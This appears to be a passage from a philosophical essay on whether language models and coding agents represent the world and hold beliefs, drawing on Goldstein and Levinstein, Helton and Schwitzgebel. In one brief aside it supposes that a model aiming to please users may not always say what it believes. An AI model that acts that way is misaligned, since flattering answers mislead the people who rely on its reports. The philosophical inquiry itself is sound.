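Goldstein and Levinstein treat whether language models represent the world and whether they have beliefs as separate questions. They argue that there is strong evidence for representation, because models meet the main conditions that philosophers have proposed for it. Some of the models' internal states carry information about the world, affect the output, support reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent and result from a selective process. The Othello model is one of their main examples. Belief also requires stable dispositions to act, and they consider the evidence that models have these less decisive.

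Coding agents, they write, seem to be natural candidates for having beliefs about the state of the code, a desire to satisfy the user, and intentions in the form of a plan. But they note that the user sets the goals, that each session starts without memory of the last, and that training may produce shallow habits that vary with the prompt. The first of these complications seems the least serious for beliefs, since an employee can believe that a file is in a certain folder even if she is looking for it only because her manager told her to.

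They regard instability as potentially the most serious threat. If a small change in wording makes a model act quite differently, it is hard to attribute lasting beliefs or goals to it. They suggest two possible replies. Each session might produce a separate agent with its own beliefs, or a stable aim, such as pleasing the user, might explain the varying answers, in which case models don't always say what they believe.

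The first answer works for errors about files, because the false content often comes from the session's record. It doesn't help when the same agent acts differently at different points in a session for no good reason. It also doesn't help when two agents with identical contexts choose different folders, unless both took the file's location to be uncertain.

Researchers can test for this kind of uncertainty by varying the penalty for a mistake. As with the unchecked mkdir command, a check is worth making when the expected loss from skipping it is greater than the loss from making it. Suppose a check loses the agent 1 point, and the agent skips it when a mistake would lose 10 points but makes it when a mistake would lose 30. The agent then acts as if the probability that the record is wrong is between 1/30 and 1/10. Wilder points to the theory behind this method, in which sufficiently coherent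 choices reveal the probabilities that guide them. If an agent checks equally often whatever the penalty, its checking is a habit and doesn't reveal such a probability. Herrmann and Levinstein doubted that the method would work for models because it was unclear whether models had preferences, and an agent that ignores penalties would support their doubt.

The philosopher Grace Helton argues that anyone who has a belief ought to change it when there is strong evidence against it, and that nobody ought to do what they can't do. A state that a system can't change in response to such evidence is therefore not a belief. Goldstein and Levinstein consider whether this rules out beliefs in language models, whose weights stay fixed after training. They reply that models change their states in response to new text within a session, and that beliefs can be temporary, since people have beliefs that they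 later forget. An agent that corrects its mistake about a file's location would meet Helton's condition for that session, even if it starts the next one with the same mistake.

*Does AI Have a Mind?* (2025), an article on Goldstein's research in his university's magazine, HKU Bulletin, answers "No, not yet". Goldstein's paper is more guarded. It calls the data inconclusive and the impressive work of current agents "hard to dismiss".

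### Schwitzgebel's robot and the missing pills

Schwitzgebel's *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"* treats belief as a pattern of dispositions. To believe that plaid dungarees are hideous is to be disposed to say so, to refuse to wear them, to think less of a friend's taste when he buys a pair, and to feel revolted at the sight of them. The underlying processes don't matter as long as they support this pattern. He compares beliefs with personality traits such as extraversion, which consists in being outgoing in its various forms, not in the brain processes that cause it.

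Some of these dispositions are conscious feelings, so on Schwitzgebel's full account a system without consciousness could be at best a borderline believer. He has defended this account since 2002 and now adds a second concept for robots and language models, "belief*", which leaves consciousness out. A model believes* something if it consistently says so when asked, rarely denies it, draws the obvious conclusions from it and sticks to it until it receives evidence against it.

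His example of a robot nurse is very close to the case of the moved file. The robot has left some pills in a drawer, and someone moves them while it is away. When the pills are due, it goes back to the drawer. If it also tells others that the pills are there, asks whether somebody has moved them, and starts a search or calls for help, it is natural to say that it believed they were in the drawer. Asking whether somebody has moved the pills fits a state about the pills much better than a state about the robot's own records, so a broad enough pattern of behavior also helps to settle whether the error concerns the world or the text.

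Schwitzgebel thinks language models mostly lack even belief*, because they change their answers and contradict themselves. He makes an exception for common knowledge, such as the capital of France. In a March 2025 exchange with him, Claude 3.7 Sonnet identified the element two places to the right of manganese as iron, and a few lines later as cobalt. Newer models may be more consistent on such questions, but agents' runs still differ considerably from one another.

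The main objection comes from philosophers who identify beliefs with internal states and consider it unscientific to define belief without regard to the mechanisms that produce behaviour. Schwitzgebel replies that a definition tied to human mechanisms would rule out aliens and machines before anyone had examined them. He also rejects the claim that only an inner cause can explain an action, since we rightly say that a glass broke because it was fragile.

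That reply works for predicting what an agent will do, but it helps less in explaining a particular error. Okcu and colleagues' agent moved into a wall although it answered correctly that the way was blocked. Schwitzgebel can call this an in-between case, as he does when a person's dispositions conflict. But to find out why the agent moved into the wall, researchers would still have to look inside the model for a representation of the wall and test whether it influenced the move.
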